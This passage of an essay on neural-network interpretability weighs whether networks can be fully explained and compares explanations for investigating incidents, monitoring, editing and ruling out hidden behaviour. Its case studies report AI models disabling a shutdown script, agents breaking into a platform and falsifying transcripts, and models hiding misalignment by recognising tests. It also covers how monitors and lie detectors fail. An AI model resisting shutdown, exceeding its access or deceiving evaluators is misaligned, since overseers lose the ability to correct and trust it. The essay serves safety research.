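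Some researchers have suggested that sloppiness explains why science succeeds. In *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, the philosopher David Freeborn argues that it is at best a partial explanation. One reason to agree is that sloppiness depends on which predictions we choose. The number of non-zero eigenvalues can't exceed the number of predictions, so if we test a network on 1,000 questions with one number as the answer to each, at most 1,000 combinations of weights can matter. This limit holds whether the network has a million weights or a trillion, and however complicated its mechanism is. We also expect more combinations to matter as we test more of the unrelated facts that a language model has memorised.

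Quinn and colleagues say that a sloppy model has a simple description only if the directions we ignore are thin compared with the accuracy we need. Their model of the early universe is sloppy, but the measurements are precise enough to determine every parameter. Similarly, a description that predicts a network's average performance may ignore the parameter combinations that cause a rare failure.

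Another limitation is that the Fisher information measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the weights, not whether the network needs those weights. In the four-neuron network, B and C have output weights of 3 and −3. On an input where x2 is 1, their part of the matrix (with σ = 1) is [1, 1; 1, 1], which has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the combination that raises one weight and lowers the other, so the matrix shows that the two can offset each other. But it also makes their sum a stiff combination, even though we can delete both neurons without changing the output.

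### Borrowing renormalisation from physics

Physicists have a systematic way of discarding details, called *renormalisation*. To describe a magnet, they can replace each small block of atoms with a single average atom, work out how these averages affect one another, and repeat the process with larger blocks. Some parameters of the original description, called "irrelevant", shrink at every step until they make no difference, while the "relevant" ones still affect large-scale behaviour. Quinn and colleagues connect this to sloppiness because averaging narrows the range of possible predictions along the irrelevant directions but not the relevant ones.

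Some interpretability researchers, including Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob, want to apply these ideas to neural networks. They hope to find a principled way to ignore fine detail and keep the features that matter at a larger scale, instead of using a sparsity penalty to choose them.

One obstacle is that the neurons in a layer have no natural order, whereas it's clear which atoms in a magnet are neighbours. Treating B and C as a single unit works because they cancel, but we need to know that before we can combine them. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), an essay by a pseudonymous researcher whom Vaintrob mentors, argues that such apparent details are the real source of confusion. We need to define a circuit before we can say which circuits matter. The essay suggests looking for parts that training keeps or discards together, though this suggestion is incomplete. If its diagnosis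 is right, choosing the parts is a deeper problem than tracing them or deciding which ones matter.

### What if there is no short description?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording doubt that a trained network has a compact description. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about many kinds of object. The code is therefore much easier to understand than the network it produces. They suspect that the same is true of brains, and recommend that neuroscientists concentrate on learning and development.

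This argument assumes that a person can only understand something short, and that what a network knows about the world isn't short. Both assumptions are plausible, and the estimates of storage capacity support the second, since unrelated facts can't be compressed much. But the training code is only part of what produces the network. The same code run on X-rays instead of holiday photographs produces a network with different abilities. A full account of the training must therefore include the data, which for a large language model can be thousands of times larger than the network.

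Explaining training is also different from explaining what a particular trained network does. An explanation of training can show why networks of a certain kind become good at recognising animals, but not why one of them mistook a particular husky for a wolf. ARC's small networks are trained on a simple task, but we can't tell from the task which lists they will get wrong.

Parts of a network's behaviour may have a short description, such as a procedure for looking up any state's capital, even if the whole network does not. So if Lillicrap and Kording are right, we should give up on finding a few weights that explain everything a large model does, but we could still trace individual answers and explain procedures that the model reuses.

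### Is complexity really the problem?

Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that our understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it describes, rather than by the model's complexity. A network that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs can help us understand the disease because doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. But there is little independent evidence connecting people's faces to their sexual orientation, so when a network guesses orientation from photographs of faces, we can't tell from its accuracy whether it relies on facial structure, grooming or pose. We could know every step of its calculation and still not know what we had learned from it about sexual orientation.

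This is convincing, but it concerns what we can learn about the world by using a network. The goal of mechanistic interpretability is to explain the network itself. Even a network trained on random labels has a mechanism we could try to understand, although we can't learn anything about the world by using it.

Sullivan's point does apply to the tools researchers use to study networks. A transcoder is also a model, and it is supposed to describe the original network. We can read its features easily, but we need evidence that the network works the same way. When a cross-layer transcoder skipped the toy network's intermediate steps, its account was simple but wrong. For explanations of this kind, weak evidence can be a bigger problem than complexity.

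### Different purposes need different explanations

These arguments are partly about different goals. Someone who wants to explain one thing a model did doesn't need to understand everything it could do. The table compares four purposes.

| Purpose | Which paths do we need? | How complete must the explanation be? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating one incident | Those from the causes to the action, in one run | Enough to exclude other explanations of that action |
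| Monitoring a model | None, if some signal reliably accompanies the behaviour | The signal must cover every form the behaviour may take |
| Editing a behaviour | Often none, though they help predict side effects | Low for overriding it, high for removing it |
| Ruling out hidden behaviour | Any that could produce the behaviour | All parts that could contribute, on all inputs the model might meet |

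### Investigating an incident

Some incidents can be explained without tracing circuits. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe an investigation at Google DeepMind. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions said "please let us shut you down". The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

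That experiment identified a cause without tracing how the model weighed the two instructions. It depended on rerunning the model and on informative written reasoning, and investigators can't always count on either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. As Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research investigated using about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. It also couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

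Access to the model's activations would have given investigators a second source of evidence, but they might still have struggled to use it. An attribution graph explains one output token, usually after a short prompt, whereas an agent may write thousands of tokens and react to what other agents do. Henry quotes the Google DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those with long chains of thought. The length of the path is itself a serious difficulty here, although investigators need to explain only a few decisions along it.

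### Monitoring

A monitor can be useful without explaining how a model reached a decision. OpenAI says its system for monitoring written reasoning wasn't running during the July incident, but would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been.

Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers therefore want monitors that also use activations.

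One recent tool translates activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses two language models. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. When Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

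The tool doesn't show the steps by which Claude arrived at that belief. Training also doesn't explicitly reward the first model for accurate or readable text, only for text from which the second model can reconstruct the activation. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the first model may have made up some of the text, and that we can't trace which part of the activation produced the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this in their case studies by checking the findings with independent methods, which is harder to do for every message in a live system.

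A monitor can also be too narrow. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made up of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people without making one.

### Editing

Researchers can often override a behaviour without tracing its path or fully explaining it. For example, they can change a fact by editing layers where causal tracing doesn't locate it. Nanda and colleagues describe a case with more practical importance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognised a test,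 and sparse autoencoders were no better than this simpler method at suppressing that recognition. But the edit only partly suppressed it, so 8% may not be the true rate.

Removing something is harder, because it requires disabling every circuit that can produce it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who measures only the model's answers could easily mistake hidden knowledge for removed knowledge.

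### Ruling out hidden behaviour

Finding a hidden behaviour is much easier than showing that there isn't one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read activations as text did better than those using other tools, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. One discovery is enough to prove that a model is unsafe, but an unsuccessful search could mean that the agents looked in the wrong place.

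Testing more inputs doesn't solve this. If a model misbehaves only after one particular sequence of ten tokens, and there are 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences to test. Someone who understood the mechanism behind the misbehaviour could find the trigger without trying them all. But to rule out every trigger, we would need to show that no combination of unexplained parts that an input might activate can produce the behaviour. We would also have to work out what the remaining parts do together. Parameter decomposition addresses the first requirement most directly, but even on a small model its results fall well short of meeting it.

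Relevance is the deeper difficulty for this purpose, because we can't trace a dangerous path if we have already discarded part of it as unimportant. For a single incident, we can usually set aside everything that wasn't active, and following what happened is harder.

Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for a podcast, says Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. If that's right, developers will have to make safety decisions without that understanding.

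### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team, which announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts from a specific safety problem, picks a measurable "proxy task" that should reflect progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first, which can include prompting a model or reading its reasoning. The team accepts that much of this work is no longer mechanistic interpretability.

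The team made the change partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, and often judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. Nanda and colleagues say they could improve this score, but no one knew how small the error had to be for the features to give a trustworthy account of the model. They learned more by testing predictions. For example, they had expected classifiers based on a few features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were also disappointing for removing knowledge, but useful for discovering things that researchers hadn't known to look for.

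The team thinks interpretability's practical successes have come from very incomplete explanations, while near-complete ones still seem a long way off. It also thinks very capable AI may arrive fairly soon, so it favours work that could help before then. It doesn't rule out that the ambitious approach would succeed with more time and investment, and agrees that some researchers should pursue it, though its members disagree about how many.

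One reader replied that major scientific discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights. But they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and they suggest checking about every two weeks whether a project is making progress. A proxy task can also involve understanding a model, for example by finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in it.

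*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats a simple alternative on some task, the methods that survive will be those that score well, which may not be those that explain the most. That is a real risk, but the sparse autoencoder results show that judging methods by a measure of explanation is risky too, because researchers had such a measure and learned little from it.

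### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the sparse models, has defended the ambitious aim. Gao argues first that understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is pretending to be aligned. Gao compares this to fixing a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger to inspect the program as it runs, which often reveals several mistaken assumptions at once. The simpler method was enough in the Gemini shutdown case, but Gao's argument applies when written reasoning is missing or misleading.

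The second reason is that future AI systems may be very different from current ones. If we know why a safety method works, we have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. Nanda and colleagues agree that this matters but doubt that research on very small models will help much, because it may only uncover quirks that larger models don't share. Gao thinks that small models could reveal recurring patterns and teach researchers how to study the next larger one. How well such lessons carry over is probably their most important disagreement, and neither side has much evidence about it yet.

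Gao also argues that the ambitious approach has good ways to measure progress. The hand-found circuit for the Mary and John task included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. Circuits in the sparse models can do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen neurons and channels. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI trained those models to be easier to interpret. Gao adds that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding researchers can think of. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room for improvement, but a sceptic could equally take it as a sign that full understanding is out of reach.

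### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying how models think at several levels of abstraction.

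Lindsey says Anthropic needs interpretability now to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and use, and to predict how training will affect future models. The team worries that models' written reasoning will reveal less about what they are thinking. Lindsey adds that demand for investigations has grown because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining why a model did this often depends on knowing what it was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation influenced the decision.

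These reasons are mostly about urgency. They support spending less time on complete explanations this year, but they don't show that incomplete ones will be enough to rule out hidden behaviour. Predicting the effects of training also brings the team closer to what Lillicrap and Kording recommended, though Anthropic is still studying trained models alongside that work.
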